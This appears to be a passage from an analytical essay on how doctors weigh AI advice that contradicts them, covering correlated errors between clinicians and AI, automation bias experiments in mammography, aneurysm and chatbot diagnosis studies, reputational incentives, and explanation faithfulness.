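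That reassurance depends heavily on the expert and the system making independent errors, which is doubtful when the system learned from experts' labels. If radiologists tend to overlook a certain kind of hairline fracture, they will label those X-rays "no fracture", and a system that learns from the labels will overlook it too. If testers also use experts' labels as the correct answers, they will count these shared errors as correct and overstate the system's accuracy. A system that didn't learn from experts can still make errors on the same cases, because a blurred image is hard for both to read.

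Suppose the system is still right 90% of the time and the doctor 80%, but both are wrong in 6 cases out of 100 instead of 2.

| | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 2% | 6% |
| They disagree | 26% | 18% |
| System right when they disagree | 69% | 78% |
| Shared answer right when they agree | 97% | 93% |
| Final accuracy with s = 0.8, f = 0.4 | 91.2% | 89.6% |

Surprising advice now deserves more trust than before, because most of the system's errors occur in cases where the doctor makes the same error, and fewer occur when the two disagree. Agreement deserves less trust, and the receptive doctor no longer improves on the system because she has fewer of its errors to catch. If the doctor were more accurate than the system, correlation would make surprising advice less trustworthy.

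In the experiment with the real colorectal tool, errors overlapped by about this much. By Campagner and colleagues' counts, the endoscopist's first answer and the tool's answer were both wrong in 13% of judgements, compared with the roughly 6% expected if their errors had been independent. The endoscopists still ended with the right answer in 245 of these 1,371 cases, which the simple model doesn't allow for. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which draws on ten datasets, also reports that people's independent choices resembled the AI's when the AI was wrong.

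People may also give too much weight to agreement. Amin and colleagues model an expert who treats the AI as an independent second opinion even though she and the AI draw on the same evidence. In their rare-disease example, a second, independent alarm raises the chance of illness from 6.5% to 83%. If the system merely repeated what the doctor had already noticed, the chance would stay at 6.5%, and a doctor who believed the 83% would start treating healthy people. In their model, a weak system whose information partly overlaps with the expert's can leave her worse off than having no advice.

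Radiologists take comfort when an AI system agrees with them. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, spent ten months observing three radiology departments in an American hospital. One doctor said that when the lung-scan system finds nothing, "it puts a big smile on my face." He had more reason to be reassured than many doctors would, because the system had been trained on patients' long-term outcomes. But he and the system relied on the same scan, and his colleagues said that a scan may not clearly show parts of the lung behind the ribs, so both could miss a problem there.

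Doctors seldom know how good a system is on their own patients, let alone how far its errors overlap with theirs. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when someone in this position can be sure of gaining from the advice. Their model concerns numerical estimates, such as a forecast. If the errors are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, and the AI's estimates have at least some minimum connection with the truth, the expert can always gain by giving its advice a small weight. If the errors tend to go the same way, she has that guarantee only when

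covariance of the errors < δ × (share of the variation in her own estimates that is noise)

where δ is the smallest covariance between the AI's estimates and the truth that she is prepared to assume. So the more their errors overlap, the better the AI or the worse the expert has to be. Byun and Wilder found positively correlated errors when they compared people with language models on forecasting and social-science questions. Instructing the models to look for factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but didn't reliably remove it. These weren't medical, legal or military decisions, so the size of the overlap there is a separate question.

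### The cost of reconciling contradictory advice

Looking into a surprising recommendation takes time, whether or not the recommendation turns out to be right. Wolczynski and colleagues include this in their formula for the expected loss from a piece of advice:

expected loss = p × V(advice) + (1−p) × V(own decision) + α, if the advice contradicts the expert

Here p is the probability that the expert accepts the advice, V is the loss from a final decision (larger for worse errors), and α is the loss from reconciling the contradiction. Advice that she is sure to reject therefore adds α to the loss without changing her decision.

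In the invented example with independent errors, the receptive doctor faces 26 contradictions per 100 X-rays. She corrects 14.4 of her own errors but changes 3.2 right answers to wrong ones, a net gain of one right answer for every 2.3 contradictions. The gain can be much smaller in practice. Endoscopists in the colorectal experiment gained one right answer for about every 9 contradictions, and radiologists in the knee experiment gained one for about every 20.

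A radiologist with many scans to read may not think it worthwhile to check a surprising result closely. In the lung department that Lebovitz and colleagues observed, the system contradicted the doctor in most of the cases they saw. The doctors zoomed in on each marked spot, changed the contrast and went back to older scans. One doctor rejected one of three unexpected marks and added the other two to his findings. The breast and bone-age departments had similar systems and similar frustrations, but their doctors mostly ignored the results or accepted them without much thought. The study examined how the doctors worked, so it can't show how many of the surprising results were right.

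Wolczynski and colleagues propose, and test with simulated experts, a system that withholds advice when its expected benefit is smaller than the burden of dealing with it. But a system that withholds too many surprises may prevent the expert from learning from them. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a program chooses which of three test results a doctor will see. The most informative test should have a weight of 0.3 in her diagnosis, but she gives it 0.8. For a single patient, the program should show her only the other two tests, because her average squared error is then 0.0925, compared with 0.2525 with all three. But if she corrects her weights after one use, her error on later patients is zero with all three tests and 0.09 without the most informative one. Showing her all three therefore gives a lower total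 error over three or more patients.

Noti and colleagues assume that a doctor learns a test's true weight by using it repeatedly. But a radiologist who rarely finds out what happened to her patients may keep being surprised by the same good advice.

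## What do doctors do when an AI system disagrees with them?

Doctors sometimes accept wrong AI advice and sometimes reject correct advice. To study how often they accept wrong advice, researchers usually plant errors in the advice and count how many doctors repeat them. This shows how much damage the errors do, but not whether the advice was counterintuitive, which depends on what the doctor thought before seeing it. In the seven experiments that Campagner and colleagues reanalysed, clinicians answered before seeing the advice, so it is clear when the advice contradicted them, but many of the best-known studies didn't record a first answer.

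### Planted errors in a chatbot's diagnoses

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as the usual reference sources. Half the doctors had access to the unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. Three physicians who didn't know which version each doctor had received marked the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

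| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three cases | Raw gap | Adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points |
| Right diagnosis ranked first | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points |

The raw gap is the difference between the two groups' averages. The adjusted gap is an estimate of what that difference would have been if the groups had been alike in other respects. With only 22 doctors in each group, one could easily have had stronger doctors or a more favourable mix of completed cases. The adjustment widened the gap on both measures, so the doctors who received the errors probably had some advantage of this kind, though the trial's abstract doesn't list the factors used in the adjustment. The estimate of 14 points is also fairly uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7.

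These scores are averages over all six cases, but only three contained planted errors. If those errors did not affect the doctors' work on the other three, their reasoning score fell by about 23 points in the cases with errors, and they ranked the right diagnosis first in about 62% of those cases instead of 90.5%.

Every doctor in the trial had access to ChatGPT's advice, so part of the gap between the two groups may come from right advice helping rather than wrong advice doing harm. In an earlier trial, published in 2024, doctors who used only conventional resources had a median score of 74% under a similar marking scheme, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The doctors who saw the planted errors scored about the same. But the doctors were different and the cases may have been too, so this comparison can't settle whether the wrong advice left anyone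 worse off than no advice.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected in a reply to the trial that any inaccurate information lowers doctors' scores. A misleading note from a colleague might have lowered them just as much. No group in the trial received the same errors from a human source, so we can't tell whether the doctors gave the errors extra weight because a machine had produced them. A hospital that introduces a chatbot still needs to know how much harm the chatbot's errors do.

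The planted advice was wrong, but it may not have been surprising. The scores don't show what each doctor would have diagnosed before reading the recommendation, so an error that baffled one doctor may have seemed plausible to another.

Wrong advice also misled radiologists reading mammograms in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which presented invented suggestions as the output of an AI product. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that even very experienced readers rated only 45.5% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82.3% when it was right.

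### A classification that patients' recoveries contradicted

A doctor who accepts one wrong recommendation might learn from what happens to the patient. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this with 223 doctors in two online experiments. Each doctor imagined treating 60 patients for an invented disease, "Lyndsay syndrome", with an unproven drug. An AI system had supposedly classified 30 patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as less sensitive. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and immediately found out whether the patient recovered. At the end, the doctor rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

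The classification was meaningless because patients in both groups had the same chance of recovery. The drug worked in the first experiment but had no effect in the second.

| | Experiment 1 (105 doctors) | Experiment 2 (118 doctors) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients who got the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients who got the drug | 56% | 37% |
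| Average rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating for "less sensitive" patients | 51 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the doctors' own decisions made the false classification look true. A doctor who treated 89% of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the 30 others would see about 19 recoveries in the first group but only about 14 in the second. To discover the error, she had to compare only the patients she had treated, who recovered equally often in both groups. She also had only about three untreated "highly sensitive" patients to learn from.

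The doctors' error in the second experiment is harder to excuse. About 21 of the 30 patients in each group recovered whatever the doctor did, so the totals did not support the classification. A typical doctor also left about 19 of the "less sensitive" patients untreated, and could have noticed that they recovered just as often without the drug. The doctors still rated the useless drug as moderately effective, and those who gave it more often tended to rate it more highly.

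This advice can't have been counterintuitive at first, because the doctors had never heard of the disease or the drug and had no opinion for the AI to contradict. The conflict appeared only as the results came in. The experiments therefore tested whether doctors would give up advice that had begun to look wrong, and most didn't.

The doctors have a reasonable defence, which Vinas and colleagues partly accept. Nobody told the doctors whether the system had passed any tests. A doctor who assumes that a classification is based on thousands of patients shouldn't abandon it because of 60 of her own, and medical training encourages her to follow established classifications. Vinas and colleagues reply that the ratings, at least, should have reflected the recoveries. I find that convincing for the second experiment, where the evidence against the drug was plain, but less so for the first. The doctors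 were also volunteers on a survey website who reported their own profession, and they had far less information about each patient than they would in practice.

The results also lend some support to Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu. In an earlier version of the experiments, members of the public trusted the classification in much the same way, even though the researchers had not presented it as the work of an AI. A doctor's general attitude to AI also did not predict how closely she followed the classification in the first experiment.

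### Wrong advice in ordinary practice

Clinicians accepted wrong machine readings long before chatbots existed. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of automated heart tracings that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% patients received unnecessary drugs, including anticoagulants, which can cause serious bleeding.

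A recent trial in clinics found no sign that doctors copy a chatbot wholesale. In the trial, reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a chatbot prepared patients' cases for specialists. A statistical classifier did little better than chance at telling the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of doctors who didn't. This evidence is useful because it comes from real consultations, but the result would have been the same if doctors had ignored the chatbot or copied one bad suggestion in fifty. The comparison covered ordinary notes, with no separate count of wrong or surprising suggestions.

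### Right advice that doctors turn down

Most doctors say they would trust themselves or another doctor if an AI system disagreed with them. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In* reviews surveys from eighteen studies, in which majorities of 64% to 86% said that doctors would keep to their own judgement or consult a senior colleague. A physician interviewed for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) would "definitely defer to what I've been reliably using" if an AI recommendation conflicted with it. *Nothing works without the doctor*, whose interviews followed a test of a decision-support system, reports that doctors often went back to their own assessment when they could no longer follow the system's reasons.

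These answers concern counterintuitive advice, but they don't show whether it was right. A doctor who consults a senior colleague hasn't rejected the advice, and may be doing the best thing.

In the 2024 trial, fifty doctors worked through up to six cases each, some with a large language model and some without. Those with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model on its own scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. This hints at how much good advice doctors leave unused, but we can't tell from the scores how many saw a right answer and overrode it. The doctors had to question the model themselves, and some may never have asked for the answer that would have helped.

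An older experiment with radiologists is more informative about how doctors weigh advice they have definitely seen. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) varied whether radiologists saw an AI prediction and whether they saw contextual information about the patient that the AI didn't have. The contextual information improved their performance on average, but the AI prediction did not. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to radiologists giving the AI predictions too little weight and treating them as if they were statistically independent of what the radiologists had seen.

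In the earlier bone X-ray example, the odds that the system was right were 9 to 1 before the doctor disagreed and 9 to 4 (69%) afterwards. Suppose she gives the system's record only half its proper weight, which here means taking the square root of its odds. She then starts from 3 to 1, and her disagreement lowers the odds to 3 to 4. Because she now thinks the system has only a 43% chance of being right, she overrides it, and in such cases she will be wrong more than two times in three.

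If the system is more accurate than the doctor, assuming that their errors are independent makes this worse. In that case, overlapping errors make the system's surprising advice more likely to be right, as in the X-ray example.

These radiologists would therefore tend to reject too much good advice. But the finding about performance is an average over all cases, including those where the AI agreed with the radiologist, so it doesn't measure how they responded to surprising advice. The experiment is also several years old, and its description of doctors' habits will probably stay accurate longer than its description of AI systems. In the August 2026 version, Agarwal and colleagues still report no improvement on average.

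### What radiologists did with results they couldn't explain

Lebovitz and colleagues observed how radiologists in a hospital rejected AI advice. They spent more than 500 hours with 40 radiologists in 2019 and recorded over 1,000 diagnoses. The radiologists formed their own view before they opened the AI result, so when the two disagreed, the advice was fully counterintuitive. The tools gave no reasons for their results. One breast radiologist couldn't see why the software had marked some specks of calcium but not others on the same image that looked identical to her.

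The lung radiologists could check each surprising mark by scrolling through the CT scan's many thin slices and, for many patients, comparing older scans. They came to depend on the tool. When the service failed one afternoon, a doctor messaged and then phoned a technician, set the case aside while she waited, and reluctantly wrote her report without the AI result.

In the breast department, each radiologist read images from more than 100 patients on a typical day, with less than three minutes for each. The tool usually marked additional areas that the radiologists had already judged normal. They glanced at these areas again and dismissed them as false alarms, which one doctor called "blowing it off". They also ignored the tool when it didn't mark an area that worried them, and one radiologist said that she couldn't cancel a biopsy on that basis. As with the pneumonia program, this caution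 about reassuring advice makes sense.

Some patients may still have made an unnecessary visit. One radiologist called a woman back for more imaging because of an area that the tool hadn't marked. A colleague looked at the new images a week later and judged the area benign, so the tool had probably been right. Nobody could be sure, because the department didn't know how the patient fared in the long run.

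The children's radiologists had the simplest task, but the advice they got was perhaps the hardest to understand. They estimated the age of a child's bones by comparing an X-ray of the hand with textbook pictures, which came at one-year intervals. The software gave answers such as "11 years 8 months", and the doctors didn't understand how it could be so precise. One radiologist estimated a boy's bone age at between 8 and 9, while the software's estimate was close to 10. She checked the X-ray and the book again, found nothing new, and kept her answer. However, the doctor who ordered the X-ray mainly wanted to know whether the boy was developing normally. In published tests, the software agreed with radiologists on that question more than 95% of the time, so many of these disagreements may not have mattered.

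Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that doctors investigate surprising results when the tool reduces their uncertainty, when they have time, and when their other equipment gives them more to examine. All three conditions favoured the lung department, so a study of one hospital can't show which mattered most. The radiologist in the bone-age case tried to find out why the software disagreed with her but had only one X-ray and one book, which suggests that willingness isn't enough.

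### How a worry about reputation can make a doctor ignore good advice

A doctor may also reject advice she believes is correct. One physician interviewed for *It's still 100% on me* (2026) wanted to keep patients from learning that an AI tool had helped with a decision, because it might suggest that "I'm no better than the computer I sit in front of". The worry has some basis. *Attribution and Persuasion* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites research by Arkes and colleagues (2007) and Shaffer and colleagues (2013) in which people often regarded physicians who used computerised decision aids as less capable.

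Li and colleagues model this worry mathematically, starting from two reasons why a doctor and an AI system might disagree. In an attention difference, the system has detected something that the doctor overlooked. In a comprehension difference, both have the same findings but interpret them differently. It isn't very embarrassing for a doctor to admit she overlooked a spot on a scan, but it is a much bigger admission to say that software interprets scans better than she does.

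In an invented example that meets the model's conditions, a scan may show a spot, a shadow, both or neither. Only one of these signs is relevant in each patient, and the patient is ill exactly when that sign is present. Each sign is equally likely to be the relevant one, 40% of patients are ill, and the irrelevant sign is present in 20% of patients.

There are two kinds of doctor. A strong doctor always knows which sign is relevant, and a weak doctor judges this correctly 85% of the time. Both miss half of the signs that are present. The AI system judges relevance correctly 90% of the time and misses a tenth of the signs. None of them detects a sign that isn't there.

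Now a doctor notices a shadow but no spot. She judges that the spot is the relevant sign, so she concludes that the patient is healthy. The system recommends treating him as ill. How likely he is to be ill depends on who she is and on what the system reveals:

| What the doctor learns from the system | Strong doctor | Weak doctor |
|---|---|---|
| It found a spot that she had missed | 100% | 100% |
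| It found no spot and relied on the shadow | 3% | 81% |
| Only that it recommends "ill" | 77% | 89% |

Suppose her head of department sees her first answer, her final answer and everything the system reveals, and uses them to judge whether she is a strong doctor. In the model she cares only about his opinion. The argument then goes as follows:

1. If the system shows her a spot that she missed, she accepts the advice. A strong doctor would do the same, so it costs her nothing.
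2. If the system shows that it relied on the shadow, a strong doctor keeps her answer, because she knows that the shadow is irrelevant. A weak doctor should change hers, because the patient is 81% likely to be ill.
3. But the head of department knows that strong doctors keep their answer in this situation. A weak doctor who changed hers would give herself away, so she insists that the patient is healthy.
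4. If the system gives no reasons, even a strong doctor can't tell whether she missed a spot. She has to average over the two possibilities, and she accepts the advice because the result is above 50%.
5. Since strong doctors now accept the advice, a weak doctor can accept it too without revealing anything about herself.

The average in the fourth step is

P(ill) = P(attention difference) × P(ill | attention difference) + P(comprehension difference) × P(ill | comprehension difference)

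For the strong doctor, this is about 0.76 × 100% + 0.24 × 3%, or 77%. Because she may have missed a spot, the advice is persuasive enough to follow, but she would have rejected it if she had known it was based on the shadow.

An opaque system therefore helps weak doctors and hurts strong ones. In disagreements like this one, the weak doctor's final answer is right 53% of the time when the system explains its reasons and 89% when it doesn't. The strong doctor's accuracy falls from 99% with explanations to 77% without them. Li and colleagues prove that hiding the reasons improves the average result if strong doctors are rare enough.

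The result depends on doctors worrying about their reputation. A doctor who cares only about being right never gains from having the system's reasons hidden, and she can lose even when the system agrees with her. The system might detect a spot that she missed but classify it as irrelevant and report "healthy". If she saw the spot, she might rightly change her mind. Most doctors presumably care about both their patients and their standing, and Li and colleagues find that opacity can still help such a doctor if she cares enough about her reputation. It may stop helping if someone checks decisions afterwards, because strong doctors could then prove themselves by resisting bad advice. Li and colleagues also assume that people overlook signs but don't imagine them. If people imagined signs and never overlooked any, opacity would make the advice less persuasive.

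The evidence for this theory about doctors is indirect. Li and colleagues cite a study by Clement and colleagues (2024) in which people followed recommendations about anti-rejection drugs more closely when they saw no explanation for the individual case. That fits the model, but it doesn't show that reputation was the reason. The interviews in *Nothing works without the doctor* suggest the opposite, since those doctors were reluctant to accept advice they couldn't understand.

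The radiologists' behaviour fits the reputation explanation better. Li and colleagues argue that lung diagnosis depends mostly on spotting things, so a doctor can easily believe that she missed something, whereas breast diagnosis depends more on interpretation. The same reasoning could explain the bone-age department's behaviour. With a single X-ray in plain view, a radiologist had little reason to think she had overlooked anything, so the software's answer looked like a competing interpretation. However, time pressure also differed between the departments, which would explain some of the same behaviour even if the radiologists weren't concerned about their reputations.

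Li and colleagues also consider letting the doctor consult the system in private, so that nobody else sees her first answer or the system's recommendation. She can then change her mind without losing face, and in their model this can also make her decisions more accurate. The physician who didn't want to look like a computer's assistant was already trying to hide the tool from patients. But most Americans in the Pew survey wanted to know when AI was used in their diagnosis, and Li and colleagues note that Texas requires practitioners to tell patients.

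## Does more expertise make a better judge of AI advice?

If doctors accept wrong advice and reject right advice, a hospital might leave the decision to its most senior people, who can be experts in several senses. A senior doctor may be very good at the task, such as reading chest X-rays. She may have high standing, so that colleagues defer to her and rarely ask her to justify overruling a machine. Or she may know how this particular system tends to fail. A person can have one of these kinds of expertise without the others. A military cadet may know more about AI than his commander, and a law student may use a research tool faster than a partner does but be worse at detecting its errors.

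A doctor who is skilled at the task is more likely to be right at first, so her disagreement with an unexpected output is stronger evidence against the system. Her skill should also help when she looks at the case again. If she knows the system well, she can better judge how far to trust its track record in this case. For instance, she may know that it often mistakes a loop in a blood vessel for something dangerous. Her professional standing doesn't help her judge whether the advice is right. It makes it easier for her to act on her judgement, but it also gives her more to lose by changing her mind.

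Skill also affects how often a doctor should accept surprising advice. In the bone X-ray example with independent errors, the AI system is right 90% of the time overall. It is right in only 32% of its disagreements with a doctor who is right 95% of the time, but in 86% of its disagreements with a beginner who is right 60% of the time. The beginner should therefore accept surprising advice far more often, so a study that finds beginners defer more doesn't by itself show that they judge advice badly.

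### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

The best-known comparison by experience is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), in which Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the researchers invented the AI's suggestions, making them right for the first ten mammograms, to build the product's credibility, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

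| Radiologists | Rated correctly, suggestion right | Rated correctly, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still misrated over half of those mammograms. The Daily Beast reported that Dratsch had expected errors to mislead less experienced radiologists but found the effect on highly experienced ones surprising.

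If these rates apply to the 40 mammograms that included the errors, the three groups rated about 62%, 64% and 71% of them correctly. The invented AI was right on 70%. So the most experienced readers did about as well as a rather poor system, and the other two groups would have done better by copying it.

As with the chatbot trial, these scores don't show how much of the advice was counterintuitive, or how much of the gap comes from correct advice helping. No hospital would knowingly use a system that was wrong on 12 of 40 mammograms, so the size of the effect in real screening could be quite different.

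Experts can also miss something because an AI system missed it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI. Their median detection rate for cancers that the AI missed fell from 71% without it to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that, according to eye tracking, they looked at those cancers less often and more briefly when using AI, which gave them less chance to apply their expertise. The experiment was small and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, but the participants were trained readers doing their usual task.

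### A later test with real software

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) asked a similar question in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, using a commercial product and its real errors. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (bulges in artery walls) on 20 brain scans. They read each scan once with the software and once without, at least four weeks apart. The software had raised at least one false alarm on half of the scans.

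| | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms rated "certainly not" an aneurysm, without AI | 19 of 30 | 18 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| The same, with AI | 7 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| MRI follow-ups recommended for false alarms, without AI | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| The same, with AI | 21 | 9 | 6 |
| Real aneurysms found, without AI | 69% | 97% | 94% |
| The same, with AI | 100% | 97% | 97% |

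This time the false alarms hardly swayed the very experienced readers. One possible reason is that the false alarms were all normal features of blood vessels, half of them loops, which a specialist can learn to recognise. A BI-RADS rating is a grade on a scale, so it's harder to prove a suggested rating wrong from the image. But each group had only three readers, and one unusually careful specialist could account for much of the difference, so I don't think this refutes the mammogram result.

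The readers' suspicion increased mostly for arteries that they had confidently rated as normal without AI. These wrong alarms therefore contradicted the readers' unaided judgement, although the readers made the two judgements weeks apart.

The three inexperienced readers were the most misled, but they also gained the most. Together they correctly detected real aneurysms 36 times with the software and about 25 times without it, while recommending 12 more MRI scans for harmless findings. Because a burst aneurysm can kill, many patients would accept the extra scans in return for the extra detections. The balance would be less favourable in ordinary practice, because only about 2% of people have an aneurysm, and false alarms would therefore far outnumber real finds.

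Beginners sometimes change their minds because they trust the AI rather than because they have seen something new. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents why they had revised their assessments of mammograms after seeing AI output. When they changed a rating, they were about as likely to say that they trusted the AI more than themselves as that it had pointed out something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, they mainly cited trust in the AI.

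### Right advice for doctors outside their specialty

Emergency doctors often have to read X-rays at night, when no radiologist is available. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) compared 106 radiologists with 117 doctors from internal and emergency medicine. Each doctor reviewed eight chest X-rays, six of which counted in the analysis. Every X-ray came with a correct written finding and diagnosis, and some also had arrows pointing to the area the diagnosis was based on. The researchers told some doctors that this advice came from an AI system and others that it came from a human radiologist.

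The arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points among non-radiologists and 3.4 among radiologists, but only the non-radiologists' gain was statistically significant. Gaube and colleagues suggest two reasons. The radiologists had little room to improve, since their accuracy reached 94.6% with arrows and advice labelled as AI, and the arrows seemed to help them too on the hardest X-ray. A radiologist may also know where to look after reading the written finding. An emergency doctor may need the arrow to find the place, which she can then inspect herself instead of taking the diagnosis on trust.

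The contrast between the groups is weaker than it sounds. The increases of 5.7 and 3.4 points aren't far apart, and a significant result in only one group doesn't establish that the groups differ.

The measure of accuracy is also a problem because all the advice was right, so doctors could get a diagnosis right simply by agreeing with it. An arrow could have improved accuracy by making the advice more persuasive, even if it didn't help doctors check it. In an earlier experiment with the same X-rays, some of the advice was wrong, and doctors often failed to reject it.

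Specialists can benefit as well when the task is hard for everyone. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, ten lung cancer specialists and ten other doctors predicted whether real patients' cancer would be brought under control, first alone and then with a model's prediction and the factors behind it. The specialists' sensitivity, the share of "yes" cases they identified, rose from 68% to 83%. The other doctors' rose from 77% to 90%. The doctors had little skill at this task to begin with, and their overall accuracy rose only from 57% to 65%. No group saw the predictions without the explanations, so the improvement can't be credited to the explanations in particular.

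### When the contradiction comes late

An expert's standing may matter most if she has already committed to an answer. *The Devil's Advocate* describes an experiment in which 30 experienced rehabilitation doctors diagnosed swallowing disorders from videos. Each doctor used both a one-step arrangement, seeing the AI's advice while making the diagnosis, and a two-step arrangement, making a diagnosis before seeing the advice.

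Neither arrangement was always better. In cases of medium difficulty, seeing the advice second led doctors to reflect and improved their results, but in difficult cases it could make their results worse. Seeing the advice from the start reduced resistance to it but risked automation bias in simpler cases.

The proposed explanation for the difficult cases is that a doctor who receives advice late tends to compare it directly with her own judgement. If the advice contradicts her, it threatens her identity as an expert, especially if she is senior and her credibility depends on deciding for herself. This differs from the reputation model of Li and colleagues, in which a doctor worries about what her head of department will think. A threat to identity could affect her even if nobody else saw her first answer.

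I find the timing effect easier to believe than its explanation. People may stick to an answer because they have just spent effort on it, whatever their rank. A better test would compare senior and junior doctors who were equally confident and equally accurate before the AI contradicted them. If the senior doctors still resisted correct advice more, the identity explanation would have much stronger support. The abstract gives only the direction of the effects, which could be small, and estimates from 30 doctors could be imprecise.

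In the seven experiments that Campagner and colleagues reanalysed, clinicians answered before seeing the AI's advice. If committing to an answer makes people more resistant to advice, these experiments may overstate how often doctors would reject correct advice in a hospital that showed it to them from the start.

### Explanations that fit what the expert already believes

Becoming skilled at a task also gives people beliefs about what counts as a good reason. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023), Han, Ektefaie and colleagues tested how these beliefs affect trust, using 22 doctors and 22 computer science students. Participants saw images that a model had classified, along with explanations, and decided whether they would recommend the model. Each explanation highlighted a region of the image, which was either relevant to the classification or plainly irrelevant, and included a score for faithfulness,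 which is how well the explanation reflects the model's actual behaviour. The researchers made up both the highlights and the scores, and told participants that all the models were 97% accurate.

For chest X-rays, the doctors' trust depended mainly on whether the highlighted region made medical sense. On a scale from −2 to 2, a sensible region raised their average trust by 1.81 points when the explanation was faithful and by 1.11 when it was unfaithful. Faithfulness added 0.82 points when the region was sensible and only 0.11 when it wasn't. Neither faithfulness effect passed the study's strict test for significance, but the 0.82-point effect is too large to conclude that doctors ignored faithfulness.

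A test with butterflies helps to separate the effect of skill from that of professional standing. Han and colleagues taught the students, but not the doctors, to tell male from female monarch butterflies. The students then favoured explanations that highlighted the right part of the wing, much as the doctors had with X-rays, but the doctors showed no such preference with butterflies. The preference therefore seems to come from knowing something about the task, and a short lesson was enough to produce it.

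Han and colleagues call this a cognitive bias, but it is partly sensible. If a faithful explanation shows that a pneumonia detector looks at an irrelevant part of the X-ray, a doctor has good reason to distrust the detector, even if it scores 97%. Her mistake is to trust an unfaithful explanation because it highlights the place where a doctor would look, even though it reveals almost nothing about the model.

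The habit causes a different problem when advice is new and correct. In an invented example, a system that chooses between two answers gives an expert 100 surprising recommendations, of which 70 are right. She accepts only those whose explanations fit what she already knows.

| | Experts already know the right reasons | Some right reasons are unknown to experts |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice with a familiar explanation | 65 of 70 | 20 of 70 |
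| Wrong advice with a familiar explanation | 10 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Right answers if she accepts familiar explanations only | 85 | 40 |
| Right answers if she accepts everything | 70 | 70 |

In the first column, her knowledge leads her to reject most of the errors, but in the second it leads her to reject most of the discoveries, because a faithful explanation of a new pattern will look wrong to someone who has never heard of it. A more faithful explanation could even make her reject the advice faster.

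The experiment contained no such discovery, since doctors already know how to tell pneumonia from a collapsed lung. It shows the habit, but the harm to new advice is an inference. The pneumonia project is a counterexample, because the clash between the asthma rule and medical knowledge exposed a real danger. But besides rejecting the rule, the doctors in that project worked out why the data might contain it.

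In *Transparent AI* (2025), Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues respond to these findings by recommending that organisations train experts to evaluate faithfulness. The advice is reasonable, but a doctor can't judge faithfulness by looking at a highlighted image. Han and colleagues developed their own score because they knew of no single measure that people could easily interpret.

### Knowing how the system fails

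A doctor doesn't necessarily learn a system's weaknesses by using it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone evaluated it independently. A test on 38,455 hospital stays found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, so even a very skilled doctor would have had difficulty estimating how often the model missed sepsis.

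General knowledge of AI may not be enough either. In the X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, doctors who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly were more accurate. But accuracy meant agreeing with advice that was always right, so these doctors may just have been more willing to agree. The chatbot trial with planted errors can't show whether AI training helps, because all 44 doctors had taken the AI course.

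Seeing a system make mistakes can also make doctors trust it less in general without helping them much to spot the next mistake. Gaube and colleagues compared doctors' ratings of the same kind of correct advice in their two experiments. The AI's advice averaged 4.96 out of 7 in the experiment that also included errors and 5.28 in the one that didn't, while the human radiologist's advice averaged 5.28 and 5.26. Seeing errors may have led doctors to rate even the AI's correct advice lower, but the two groups took part two years apart, so something else may explain the difference.

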